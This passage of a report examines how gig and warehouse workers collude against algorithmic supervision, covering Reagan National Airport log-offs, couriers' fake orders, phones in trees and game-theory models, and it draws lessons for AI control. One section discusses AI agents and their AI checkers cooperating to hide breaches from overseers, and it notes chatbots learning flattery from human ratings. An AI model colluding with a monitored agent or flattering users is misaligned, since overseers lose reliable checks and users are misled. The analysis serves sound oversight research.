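# Collusion by monitored workers against algorithmic supervision, and what it suggests for AI control

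## Software as supervisor, and what counts as collusion

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, measure, pay or discipline workers, jobs once done by human managers. Researchers coined the term in 2015 to describe how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft direct their drivers, according to Rosenblat and Stark's *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, Cheon and Erickson (2025) have since applied the term to the scanners and screens that pace those workers, and they point to similar software in call centres, hospitals, hotels and banks.

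Workers have found ways to defeat such software, some of which require several people. Drivers have logged off together, and other workers have covered for absent colleagues or made deals with whoever keeps the records. This history is relevant to AI safety because companies increasingly give work to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and use other AI systems to check the results. Nobody yet knows how readily the agents and their checkers might cooperate against the company, but human workplaces have dealt with the problem for far longer.

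### Measure, compare, act

An automated supervisor measures something about an agent's conduct, compares the measurement with a target, and acts on the difference. Surge pricing in ride-hailing follows this pattern. In rough outline, the software counts the drivers logged in to an area, compares that number with the number of passengers asking for rides, and raises the fare if there are too few drivers, which should attract more of them.

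The same app also supervises drivers individually. Rosenblat and Stark found that in 2015 Uber expected drivers to accept 80 or 90 per cent of ride requests and, in San Francisco, to cancel no more than 5 per cent. Drivers who cancelled unprofitable rides risked "deactivation", meaning suspension or permanent removal from the app. Some drivers could earn a guaranteed hourly sum, typically if they accepted 90 per cent of requests, completed at least one trip an hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of every hour.

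In an Amazon warehouse, a barcode scanner logs the item, the shelf and the time since the previous scan, and software turns these into an hourly rate. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that a newly hired picker, who takes goods from shelves, must manage a little over 200 items an hour, or about one every 18 seconds. The figure for the busiest seasons was 420. A worker who falls short may face discipline and eventually dismissal, though here human managers share the third step with the software.

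Such a supervisor can go wrong because it registers only signals of work, not the work itself. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who trained new staff, scanned almost nothing while teaching: "looking at my time I'm doing nothing". To avoid a mark for idleness, the trainer had to type in a code explaining the gap, and such a code is only as reliable as the person typing it. Anyone who can produce the signal without doing the work can also exploit the supervisor's reliance on signals. Surge pricing depends on a signal too, since its calculation doesn't count a driver who is sitting in a parked car with the app switched off.

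### Five forms of conduct

Workers exploit the gap between signal and work in different ways, so separate names for them are useful. In the table, "agent" means any person or AI system the supervisor monitors.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual gaming | One agent raises its own measured score without doing the work the score stands for. | A driver ends a trip early so that the fare drops and the passenger may leave a better rating. |
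| Shared know-how | Agents tell one another how the supervisor works, and each then acts alone. | Drivers swap tips about the app in an online forum. |
| Joint action | Several agents agree to do the same thing because it works only if enough of them take part. | Drivers log off at the same moment so that the fare rises. |
| Mutual cover | One agent produces the signal that hides another's absence or breach. | A worker scans the badge of a colleague who has gone home. |
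| Side deal | A monitored agent comes to an agreement with whoever checks it or keeps its records. | An employee splits a bonus with the clerk who enters the attendance figures. |

Collusion is cooperation among agents against the interest of the party they work for. Only joint action, mutual cover and side deals count, because these tactics need someone else's help at the moment of use. Rosenblat and Stark found Uber drivers who cut trips short in the hope of a better rating, which a driver can do without an accomplice, even if the idea came from a forum. Logging off to push up the fare, however, depends on other drivers joining in, since a driver who does it alone mostly just loses fares. Similarly, an absent worker needs a colleague to scan their badge or a clerk who agrees to change the attendance record.

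Sharing know-how can still make collusion easier. Uber communicated with its drivers almost entirely by e-mail and text message, so forums became a main place for them to learn how the system worked. People who trade tips in a forum can also use it to agree on a time to log off together.

Economists and lawyers usually define collusion more narrowly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as secretive cooperation at the expense of someone else, with price-fixing firms as the classic case. The broader sense used here covers joint action that harms the overseer's interest, whether or not it is secret. Drivers who announce a log-off in public are still acting jointly. Cheon and Erickson judged that the tricks their interviewees described were largely in line with management's own wish for high output, so two workers who used such a trick together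 would be breaking a rule without colluding.

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which each party watches the others' moves and matches them without communicating. German petrol stations are the best-known suspected case involving software. After many of them adopted pricing programs in 2017, margins over wholesale prices rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude.

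Agents can also act alike without coordinating, which is called correlated behaviour. If a hundred drivers each go home because they are tired of the rain, the number of logged-in drivers falls just as it would if they had agreed to log off. The problem is especially acute with copies of a single AI model, which may make the same choice because they are the same. Correlated behaviour can hurt an overseer as much as collusion does, but cutting off communication between the agents would not prevent it.

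### Resistance to unfair management

Many workers regard all of this as a fair answer to unfair treatment, and much of the scholarship is on their side. The survey of earlier research that accompanies *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber drivers, covers nine works, which use terms ranging from "resistance" to "coping". One of them, by Kellogg and colleagues (2020), uses "algoactivism" to describe actions from one worker's practical workaround to organising, public argument and lawsuits. The term is useful for studying labour relations, but it is too broad for an overseer who wants to know whether two people are falsifying a record, because it covers both a lone driver's workaround and a court case.

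Workers who resist have specific grievances. Uber drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's study had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare of $5 left the driver at most $3.20 after Uber's charges, before the cost of running the car. "If we're independent contractors, we should have the right to refuse," one driver told the researchers. At Amazon, some warehouse workers learned from colleagues rather than from the company that the system was tracking them.

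An older view holds that a worker's tricks can be a form of consent to the system as well as resistance to it. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, on whom Cheon and Erickson draw, worked in an aeronautics factory where the machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. The game gave them satisfaction and relief from tedium, and it also raised the company's surplus.

Even the authorities have disagreed about how much supervision is fair. In December 2023 France's data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), three of the scanner's indicators were illegal. The first flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, the second recorded pauses of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded pauses of between one and ten minutes. Two years later the Council of State, the country's highest administrative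 court, found all three lawful and reduced the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court reasoned that the first indicator was used to catch storage errors and did not set a pace, that the second did not record short pauses, and that the third covered only the time around scheduled breaks. The court agreed with CNIL, however, that Amazon had no good reason to keep every indicator for 31 days.

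This report uses "collusion" to describe a structure, without judging the people involved, because the term would be of little use if such disputes had to be settled first. The definition takes the overseer's standpoint because the overseer is the one who loses sight of what is going on, whether the people cooperating are cheats or have every right to be angry.

### Why AI control depends on checkers that do not cooperate

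AI control refers to measures meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are not trustworthy. Overseers do not assume that a system shares their aims, and they allow for the possibility that it may try to undermine their controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes one approach under study, in which people monitor a more capable, untrusted system with the help of weaker AI systems that they have better reason to trust.

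The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review, gives two reasons why people alone could not supervise AI systems adequately: many decisions come too fast for a person to examine, and human reviewers tend to trust an AI system more than they should. AI systems therefore do part of the checking, which begins to resemble a workplace where one employee signs off another's work.

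Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one task out of a hundred, and a separate checker catches nine in ten of these breaches. One task in a thousand then contains an undetected breach. If the checker cooperates with the agent, that rate rises back to one in a hundred. The overseer may then be worse off than with no checker, because the checker reports every task with a breach as clean.

Hammond and colleagues likewise argue that safety proposals in which one AI system examines or argues against another rely on the systems having different objectives, and that collusion removes this difference. Casper and Mindermann add that the checkers' trustworthiness remains unverified, a gap that grows as AI developers use more AI in their internal research and safety oversight.

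Hammond and colleagues cite a more optimistic view from Eric Drexler, who argued in 2022 that overseers could prevent such cooperation fairly easily by restricting communication between the systems and giving them different designs, training data and objectives. Firms do something similar when they rotate auditors or keep the cashier away from the ledger. Hammond and colleagues were less confident, mainly because very few researchers had by early 2025 tested how well the proposed safety schemes withstand collusion.

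### What a comparison has to show

Warehouse workers and AI models differ in so many ways that a superficial similarity between their tricks proves little. An overseer of AI agents can learn something useful from a human case only if both the tactic and the conditions that let it succeed are similar.

The drivers' log-off works only if the software treats their absence as a shortage of drivers, they can agree on a time, and enough of them join in. They must also deal with free riders, who stay online and collect the higher fare that the others have produced. Anyone applying this case to AI agents has to check each condition, because some may be missing, and a missing condition can make collusion easier as well as harder. For example, free riding tempts drivers because they compete with one another for passengers. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents might have complementary interests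 from the start, in which case they would have much less rivalry to overcome.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, lists conditions of this sort that deserve study: the agents' similarity, communication, number, environment and objectives. The foundation adds that it is unlikely to fund work that only shows a correlation between some condition and collusion in one setting. That standard is sensible for the human evidence too, because a tactic found both among drivers and in a quite different workplace, under the same conditions, is a better guide than a vivid story from a single workplace.

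Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a flawed proxy for good behaviour, and the chatbots sometimes learn to flatter users. This closely resembles the driver who ends a trip early for a better rating. In both cases, the reward depends on a score that the rated party can influence without doing better work. But both are individual gaming, so the parallel does not show whether two AI systems would cover for each other.

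Knowing when collusion fails is at least as useful to an overseer as knowing when it succeeds. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* reviews a 2021 study by Rahman of platform workers who could not work out how an algorithm was evaluating them, and concludes that this opacity undermined coordinated resistance. People who do not know what the software rewards have trouble agreeing on how to respond. Keeping the rules secret might similarly hamper AI agents that had to agree on a plan, but it would protect less against copies of one model that react alike without a plan.

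## Interviews and forum studies of drivers

Most of what outsiders know about log-offs comes from drivers themselves. Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and read 1,012 posts on the online forum UberPeople.net. The University of Warwick quoted a forum exchange in an August 2017 press release. One driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge," and another warned that Uber would find out. The first replied, "They already know cos it happens every week," and added that "deactivation en masse" was coming soon.

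The university presented this exchange as evidence that drivers organised mass switch-offs. It shows that one driver asked others to stay offline and believed that Uber already knew about the practice, but it can't show how many drivers complied or whether the fare rose. The press release presents the last remark as announcing a switch-off, but Uber also calls its bans "deactivation", so the driver may have been predicting a wave of bans.

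The academic papers claim less. *Hands on the Wheel*, a conference paper by Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), sorts drivers' responses into guessing how the system works, resisting it, switching to rival platforms and gaming it. Drivers can do much of this alone. Some accepted the first passenger of a shared UberPOOL ride and then logged off, which spared them the detour for a second. One ignored UberPOOL requests for two or three days, after which the app stopped sending them. A later journal article, *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021), is explicitly a study of drivers' perceptions, supplemented by interviews with Uber executives and engineers. Such a study can help explain why drivers might want to manipulate fares, but it is poor evidence of how often they succeed.

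Zalmanson has since described the log-off findings modestly. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes him as saying that the team found "some incidents" in 2016 and 2017 in which drivers tried to coordinate online to avoid certain areas so that a shortage would push up prices. "Some incidents" suggests a much lower frequency than "every week". Zalmanson added that only Uber could detect such patterns with near certainty.

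The forum may have mattered most as a place where drivers' private annoyances became shared complaints. For instance, drivers believed that Uber withheld rides from them as they neared a bonus. According to the paper's conclusions, quoted by Solman (2017) in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, drivers told such stories on the forum and others echoed them, "creating an urge to act".

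Surges can also follow log-offs that are correlated but involve no collusion. In PoPville's *UberX driver responds to concerns about surge pricing* (2015), a driver in Washington, D.C. insisted that collaboration did not exist, because drivers did not know one another or where the others were. The driver said that bored drivers logged out when business was slow, and that if enough of them did so, the next burst of requests set off surge pricing.

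### The log-off at Reagan National Airport

Four years later, drivers in the same city described the kind of collaboration the PoPville driver had ruled out. In May 2019 the local television station WJLA reported on a waiting lot outside Reagan National Airport, where 120 to 150 Uber and Lyft drivers gathered, sometimes for hours, before the evening rush. According to the opening of the report, reproduced by the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library (2020), they all switched off their apps "for a minute or two" several times a night.

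The drivers knew when flights landed, and one told WJLA that everybody turned off their apps five minutes beforehand. Another account, in the travel blog Live and Let's Fly, quotes a driver who said that men stood at the corners of the lot and told the others when to turn off their apps. One person then watched the price. Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* reports that this person used a different app. When the price had risen far enough, the organisers told the others to turn their apps back on. "That's when we say everybody on," the man who ran the operation said in The Points Guy's *Here's Why Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Purposely Surging Prices* (2019).

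The usual threshold was a surcharge of about $13, though drivers also mentioned $10, $12 and sometimes $19. They complained of earning as little as $4 for an airport ride in rush-hour traffic. If the driver received all of a $13 surcharge, the pay for such a ride would more than quadruple in exchange for a minute or two offline after a long wait.

Several outlets covered the log-off, but they all relied on WJLA, so their agreement adds little evidence. According to The Points Guy, WJLA's video showed the organiser telling drivers to keep waiting as the price rose, so the evidence for the signal doesn't depend only on what drivers said afterwards. The claim that everyone took part does depend on their accounts. One driver answered "Yes 100 percent" when asked whether everyone joined in, and nobody seems to have counted.

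The timing is also slightly odd. If the drivers turned off their apps five minutes before a flight landed and turned them back on within two minutes, the fare must have risen before that flight's passengers could request a ride. This is possible if the software raises fares in anticipation of demand. *Can Uber drivers really manipulate surge pricing as reported in the media?* (Avedian, 2019) says Uber's software does this at airports. But Avedian, who drives for Uber, doubted the report, writing that such a scheme would take "massive coordination" and that the men in the lot probably wanted publicity.

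Uber told reporters that the behaviour was neither widespread nor permissible, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said that drivers who did it could lose their accounts. Both companies had an interest in playing the matter down, and the drivers had an interest in appearing united. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, did not deny the practice. Uber also acknowledged that a manipulated price rise can be hard to tell from a natural one, according to Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* (2019).

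In June WJLA reported that drivers from across the country had come forward with similar stories. It found no evidence of log-offs at Washington's other two big airports, Dulles and Baltimore. Avedian attributed this to their lack of a central lot where drivers had to wait. That may be true of Baltimore, but Washingtonian's *It Just Got More Expensive to Take Uber or Lyft* (2015) quotes an airport official as saying that both National and Dulles were getting waiting areas for ride-hailing drivers. If Dulles did get its lot, having a place to gather was not enough to lead drivers to log off together.

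### Couriers' chat groups and artificial orders

Food couriers spend most of the day scattered across a city and do much of their talking in private chat groups. *The emergence of algorithmic solidarity* (Yu, Treré and Bonini, 2022) draws on interviews with 12 Chinese couriers and four months of reading seven such groups, with hundreds of members, on the messaging app WeChat. None of the couriers used the chat function in the platforms' own apps. Hardly anyone spoke in the WeChat groups that their employers ran, because a complaint there could get them in trouble with a superior. In the private groups, couriers shared news about bonuses and traffic and tried to work out how the software assigned orders.

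*Resistance, accommodation, or assimilation?* (2025) observes that researchers often interpret this kind of solidarity as resistance. Much of it does the platform no harm. For example, couriers lend one another spare batteries and help colleagues after accidents, which if anything gets more meals delivered.

Chinese platforms pay bonuses to couriers who reach a set number of deliveries or complete a series of tasks, and the sums can be large. Over the Lunar New Year of 2021, Ele.me offered full-time couriers 8,200 yuan for completing seven tasks in a row. Some couriers who fall short turn to *shuadan*, the creation of fake orders. A courier can do this alone by posing as the customer on a second phone. Alternatively, a newly opened restaurant places orders with itself, cooks nothing, and asks the courier who arrives to mark the food as delivered. The courier earns the fee and moves closer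 to the bonus, while the restaurant rises in the platform's rankings.

Yu and colleagues saw couriers discuss this openly in the private groups. One was looking for partners because "the number of orders I have completed so far is not enough". Another recommended a new dessert shop that was placing such orders. These messages are more direct evidence than a general call to log off, since they concern a particular shop or shortfall, but they don't show how common the practice is. Fear of punishment makes that harder to find out. All 12 interviewees had heard of programs that fake a courier's location or grab the better-paid orders, and all said they didn't use them because the platform would suspend couriers who did. The threat may have deterred them from using the programs, or only from admitting it.

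Bonini et al. (2023, *Cooperative affordances*) followed thousands of couriers in private chats for a year in China, India, Italy, Spain and Mexico. The couriers posted screenshots of the fees they received, which the apps did not show to other couriers. By comparing them, they learned which fees were normal and set the minimum they would accept. Once enough couriers know the going rate, each can refuse bad offers without any agreement, and the platform may have to pay more, as it would in a boycott. Yu and colleagues describe experienced couriers who refused orders from difficult areas, such as those with tall buildings and no lifts, until the platform or the customer paid more.

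Couriers may also learn things from one another that are wrong. Bonini and colleagues found that theories about the software shaped couriers' decisions even when the theories were far from the truth. In *Algorithms of Resistance*, Bonini and Treré (2024) describe Stefano, a photographer in Livorno who delivered meals for Deliveroo and once forgot to cancel a shift. His offers got worse, and colleagues in a WhatsApp group told him that the algorithm had cut his reliability score from 100 to 98 per cent. One of them taught him how to cancel without losing points. Bonini and Treré stress that this was how the couriers imagined the algorithm. They also warn against concluding that people who are active must be powerful, a mistake made in earlier studies of media audiences.

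Couriers use the same channels to stop work together. Chuxuan Liu and Eli Friedman interviewed Chinese couriers who held "mini-strikes", small and brief refusals to work that they arranged over WeChat. *Small-scale worker resistance impacts food delivery economy in China* (Dean, 2021) reports that participants could strike from anywhere and remain physically invisible, though they did not always succeed. Visible organising is risky in China. Global Voices' *China pledges to improve conditions of delivery workers* (2021) describes the organiser Chen, whose network had reached 16 WeChat groups with 14,000 members. Chen had posted a video showing that Ele.me's app stopped assigning orders to couriers just before they reached a bonus target. Uber drivers suspected their own app of something similar. The authorities arrested Chen in February 2021 on a charge that carries up to five years in prison.

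### Phones in trees

Some schemes work against other drivers as well as the company. In 2020, drivers for Amazon Flex, an app through which people deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars, noticed smartphones hanging in trees near Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops around Chicago. The app favoured drivers close to the pick-up point and could locate a phone to within about 20 feet. A phone by the door therefore received an offer before a driver waiting a block away, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*. Drivers in the scheme had linked their own phones to the ones in the trees and waited nearby.

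Rival drivers believed that an intermediary was running the operation and charging the participants. *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees* (Roberts, 2020) cites a person familiar with the scheme who thought the organiser kept $8 of an $18 hourly wage and that some of the drivers lacked the documents the job required. *Amazon Delivery Drivers Hacking Scheduling System* (Schneier, 2020) quotes the original Bloomberg report, in which a wireless consultant suggested that using several phones probably also served to avoid detection. Amazon could easily have spotted the scheme if all the routes had gone through one device.

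The phones were in plain view, and several people reported seeing them. The evidence for an intermediary is weaker, because it comes from an unnamed source and from competitors who watched from outside. The scheme seems to have ended abruptly. In the week Bloomberg published its first report, drivers several miles from the shops began to receive offers again, and a driver near one Chicago shop said the phones and the people who used to wait there had disappeared. Amazon declined to say whether it had done anything.

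### Which cases were collusion

| Case | Form | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring UberPOOL requests | Individual gaming | The driver needs no help. |
| A courier ordering from a second phone | Individual gaming | One person plays both customer and courier. |
| Comparing fees and tips in a chat group | Shared know-how | Each courier then decides alone what to accept. |
| The airport log-off | Joint action | The fare rises only if enough drivers go offline. |
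| Mini-strikes | Joint action | One absent courier makes little difference. |
| Phones in trees | Mutual cover | A phone reports a driver at the door who is somewhere else. |
| A restaurant's artificial orders | Side deal | The restaurant poses as the customer, on whose word the platform relies. |
| Bored drivers logging out | None (correlated behaviour) | The drivers have no agreement. |

Yu and colleagues list both kinds of artificial order among couriers' individual tactics, but note that the second requires a restaurant's cooperation. The distinction matters more to an overseer than to a student of labour relations, because a platform cannot watch a meal change hands and depends on other parties to the transaction to confirm that the work took place. Cameron and Rahman, in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, point out that platforms have largely handed the checking of individual tasks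 to customers, so whoever poses as the customer takes over the checking. They mention a ride-hailing version in which drivers pay friends or relatives to request a ride from them to raise their acceptance rate.

The phones in trees are the least certain case of mutual cover. A driver who hung a phone in a tree for personal use would only be gaming the app. The scheme becomes mutual cover if, as the rival drivers thought, one person maintained the false location for others. The airport log-off raised the fare for every driver in the lot at the passengers' expense, whereas the phones took work from drivers outside the scheme, who complained to Amazon.

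### What coordination needed and what broke it

Acting together seems to be the exception. Cameron and Rahman spent three years observing two platforms, one for ride-hailing and one for freelance work such as programming, and drew on 189 interviews. They focused on covert resistance by individuals. Workers had the most room to resist before a task began, when the customer could see little of what they did, and less room at each later stage. The airport drivers also acted before a task began, when they had no passenger in the car to leave a bad rating, and the app lets any driver log off.

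They also had a place to meet, so they could coordinate by shouting, while drivers on a forum must do it in writing. A forum post may reach hundreds of people, but it stays there for the company to read, and its author never learns who followed it. Men at the corners of a lot reach only those within earshot, but they can see whether anyone drives away. Private chats hide the conversation from the platform, but members still have to take one another's word for what they do on the street. Perhaps for this reason, couriers in several countries had formed smaller groups alongside the large ones. According to Bonini and colleagues, these groups had five to ten members, all of whom had become friends.

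Low pay was a complaint in nearly every case, and a sudden cut could quickly lead to action. When the Indian delivery platform Swiggy announced lower pay on 9 August 2020, a few couriers started a WhatsApp group and invited others. Ten days later, more than 500 people were protesting outside the company's office in South Delhi. But drivers at airports with no reported log-offs also resent their pay, so low pay can't explain why some groups act and others don't.

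The size and speed of the reward probably help to explain it. An airport driver learned within minutes whether the log-off had worked, and everyone who took a ride at the higher fare gained directly. Couriers who strike give up a day's income for a concession that may never come and that would also benefit those who keep working, so free riding is a much bigger problem. In November 2020, couriers in Milan protested against a new labour contract. Bonini and colleagues found that the protesters had planned the action carefully in new chat groups, but some couriers kept delivering. The protesters stopped them, broke their phones, beat them and destroyed the food.

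Drivers at the airport had two reasons not to stay online while the others logged off. A driver who did would probably have received a request at the ordinary fare, which the men in the lot considered too low to be worth taking, and would have had to leave in front of everyone else. Neither reason applied to drivers outside the lot. As the fare rose, newcomers who knew nothing of the arrangement would have become more likely to switch on their apps and bring it down. None of the press accounts describes this happening, but none describes a failed log-off of any kind, and drivers have little reason to tell reporters about one.

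Suspicion is easier to document. The second driver on the forum assumed that Uber would notice, and when WJLA broadcast its report, drivers elsewhere were angry that the secret was out. On Reddit they joked about a "Surge Club" whose first rule was not to talk about it. The secrecy that protects such a scheme also makes recruiting difficult, which would give people who already meet every evening an advantage over strangers who share an app.

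The link between a higher fare and higher pay may have weakened since then, at least in Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had obtained their own data from the company. Early in 2023 Uber introduced a pricing system in London under which the passenger's fare and the driver's fee vary independently. Over the next year, Uber's median share of the fare rose, and its share reached 50 per cent on some trips. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work. They can't see what a passenger paid for a given trip, so if they all logged off and the fare went up, they could no longer be sure of getting any of the increase.

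## Price data and models of log-offs and refusals

Nobody counted the drivers who switched off their apps at Reagan National Airport, but researchers recorded the fares. For *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019, shortly after WJLA's first report from the waiting lot. The estimates covered 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Sixty-three routes started at airports and the rest at train stations, convention centres and other places in cities. A program requested the fare on each route every 2 to 30 seconds, for three to seven days per location.

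The estimates are the prices Uber quoted to anyone planning a trip. They show when a fare jumped but not how many drivers were logged in, so the researchers had to infer the drivers' conduct from how prices changed.

### Telling surges from traffic

An Uber fare includes a base cost and a surge fee. The base cost depends on the length and duration of the trip, so it rises slowly as traffic builds up, while the surge fee can jump within minutes. The researchers calculated the base cost from Uber's disclosed rates per mile and per minute, then subtracted it from the quoted fare to get the surge fee. They divided the surge fee by the base cost to put cheap and expensive routes on the same scale, and recorded how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next.

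They then set aside the minutes in which the price did not change and fitted two bell curves, centred on zero, to the rest. The narrow curve describes traffic and rounding errors, with typical changes of about 0.3 per cent of the base cost per minute. The wide curve describes surges, with typical changes of about 5 per cent. Its width measures how strong the surges at a location are, and its weight measures how much they contribute to the price changes there. Brussels and Johannesburg had almost no surges, San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent ones, and Reagan National had strong and frequent ones.

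Reagan National had two kinds of surge. On Tuesday 4 June, the fare stayed high from 7.30 to 9.00 and from 16.00 to 19.30. Traffic explains this well enough, because drivers stuck on the road cannot pick up new passengers. But Schröder and colleagues could not explain by traffic a series of short surges between 19.00 and 3.00, each lasting about 20 minutes and peaking at about $10.

Arriving passengers did not explain the evening surges either. The researchers found a correlation of at most 0.31 between the surges and the number of seats on landing planes, where 1 would be a perfect match. Taxi records from 2017 also showed fairly steady demand on a typical Tuesday. Uber's premium service, Uber Black, hardly surged at the airport that day, although its customers came off the same planes. Schröder and colleagues concluded that changes in the supply of drivers caused the short surges, or at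 least contributed heavily to them.

This fits the drivers' story, though not perfectly. Logging off five minutes before each landing should have tied the surges to arrivals, but a plane landed about every two minutes, so almost any moment was five minutes before some landing. The drivers also said they went offline for a minute or two, whereas the surges lasted 20 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the software, since platforms usually limit how fast prices can change, as Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022) note in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*.

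The peaks were all about the same height because Uber had capped the surge fee after the press reports. The drivers in the lot had usually waited for a surge of about $13. If they caused the surges in June, the cap had reduced their extra pay but not ended the practice.

### Why similar prices do not prove collusion

The same pattern of strong, frequent surges appeared in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two places in New York. Schröder and colleagues thought drivers were probably causing shortages at some of these locations, but wrote that the similarity did not directly imply that drivers had caused every surge. Confirming that they had might require observing the supply of drivers directly, and those data are not public.

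A sudden crowd of passengers can raise fares as abruptly as a sudden shortage of drivers. All 12 train stations in the sample had strong surges. In their appendix, the researchers suggest this could happen without collusion, because a train brings more people than a plane and they reach the street at about the same time. One of the two New York locations was a train station.

The locations also did not fall into separate groups, so someone had to choose a cut-off for how closely a location's statistics matched Reagan National's. The locations selected included Los Angeles and Lisbon, whose price curves lacked the strong and frequent surges found at the others. Even a real shortage of drivers would not prove an agreement, since bored drivers logging off independently could produce the same curve.

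### A game between two drivers

Schröder and colleagues also asked when drivers would have a reason to log off. In their simplest model, two drivers wait at the same place for an average of D customers, where D lies between 1 and 2. Each driver decides whether to stay online. If the number of drivers online, S, is smaller than D, the fare is

base fare + maximum surge × (D − S) / D.

Passengers pay the base fare when both drivers are online, and the full surge is added when both are offline. A driver who has logged off can log back on and accept a customer before the software lowers the fare.

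If both drivers log off or both stay online, they share the customers equally, and each can expect D/2 rides. If only one logs off, the driver who stays online is certain to get a customer at the raised fare, and the driver who logged off comes back to the remaining rides, D − 1 on average. The table shows one driver's expected earnings under these rules with a base fare of $10.

| Demand (D) | Maximum surge | Both online | Online, other offline | Offline, other online | Both offline |
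|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $20 | $7.50 | $16.67 | $8.33 | $22.50 |
| 1.2 | $20 | $6.00 | $13.33 | $2.67 | $18.00 |
| 1.2 | $5 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |

With demand of 1.5 and a maximum surge of $20, a driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other driver does. The driver earns $8.33 instead of $7.50 if the other stays online, and $22.50 instead of $16.67 if the other logs off too. The drivers need no agreement to do this. If each worked it out alone, an overseer would see correlated behaviour that looked like a joint log-off.

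When demand falls to 1.2 and the surge stays the same, logging off pays only if the other driver joins in. A driver who logs off alone earns $2.67 instead of $6.00. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone. Neither driver gains by breaking an agreement to log off, so each needs only confidence that the other will keep it, which a man shouting "now" at the corner of a parking lot can provide.

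With demand of 1.2 and a maximum surge of $5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The drivers earn $9.00 each if both log off and $6.00 each if neither does, but a driver who stays online while the other logs off earns $10.83. A shouted signal is no longer enough, because each driver earns more by ignoring it when the other obeys. They need a way to punish defectors, or they must expect to meet again often enough that cooperating earns more than defecting, a condition that also matters for collusion among sellers.

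In this example, with demand of 1.2, capping the surge below about $9.20 makes collusion harder by turning the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That calculation assumes that passengers will pay any fare. If higher fares drive passengers away, a high cap can also produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each dollar of surge drives away 3 per cent of passengers, and demand at the base fare is 2, so that each driver earns $10 if both stay online. With a maximum surge of $20, a driver who logs off alone earns $8. If both log off, each earns $12, but a driver who stays online while the other logs off earns $20.

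With the surge capped at $5, a driver who logs off alone earns $10.63 instead of $10. If the other driver is already offline, logging off too earns $12.75 instead of $12.50. Both drivers now want to log off, because the smaller surge leaves enough passengers for drivers who log back on. Schröder and colleagues warn of this effect and doubt that a cap like the one at Reagan National works.

### Larger groups

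A waiting lot holds many more than two drivers. In a version of the game with any number of drivers and an equal number of customers, Schröder and colleagues found that a driver who stays online always earns more than one who is offline at the same moment. The group as a whole can still earn more if some drivers log off, so every driver is tempted to free-ride by staying online while others log off.

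They also simulated an airport waiting lot loosely modelled on the one at Reagan National, with 160 drivers, two ride requests a minute and half-hour round trips. About 100 drivers are waiting at any time, and the fare stays the same until 40 of them have gone offline. If nobody logs off, drivers earn $12 an hour. They earn the most when 91 of the 160 are offline, averaging $14.39 an hour, or 20 per cent more. But more than half the drivers are then earning nothing at any moment, so they have to take turns.

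When the researchers limited each driver to 20 minutes offline and to one surge per ride, the simulated fare showed short, repeated spikes of nearly equal height, much like the real ones. The resemblance arises partly because the researchers chose some of the numbers so that surges would occur, and because the 20-minute limit directly sets the length of the spikes. They also assumed that drivers serve the group's interest, so the simulation shows what cooperation would look like in the fares but does not explain why anyone would cooperate.

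In Yu, Ma and Wierman's model of the tactic, drivers go offline when the price falls below one level and return when it rises above another. This can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver gains by deviating alone. But in a market with enough drivers and passengers, the drivers together earn less than they would at a steady price. Some get a high fare when they return, but many others get a low one as the price falls again, and all of them lose time waiting. Passengers may even pay less on average.

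The two models disagree partly because they start from different baselines. The simulated lot has a flat base fare and a large surplus of idle drivers, so drivers have much to gain when some of them withdraw. Yu, Ma and Wierman compare the log-off with a fare that already balances waiting drivers against waiting passengers. Without Uber's data, it is hard to tell which baseline is closer to Reagan National. If it is the second, the drivers there may have been making themselves worse off, though each would still have had no reason to stop alone.

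In Yu, Ma and Wierman's model, a high enough minimum fare prevents the cycles because it removes the low prices that drivers log off to avoid. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) reports that other researchers have studied bonuses and freeze periods as remedies. It also notes that the drivers in these models know the pricing rule, and that nobody knows how imperfectly rational drivers would respond to learning it. Some couriers have made decisions based on false theories about their apps, which suggests that this gap in the research matters.

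### The campaign to refuse cheap orders

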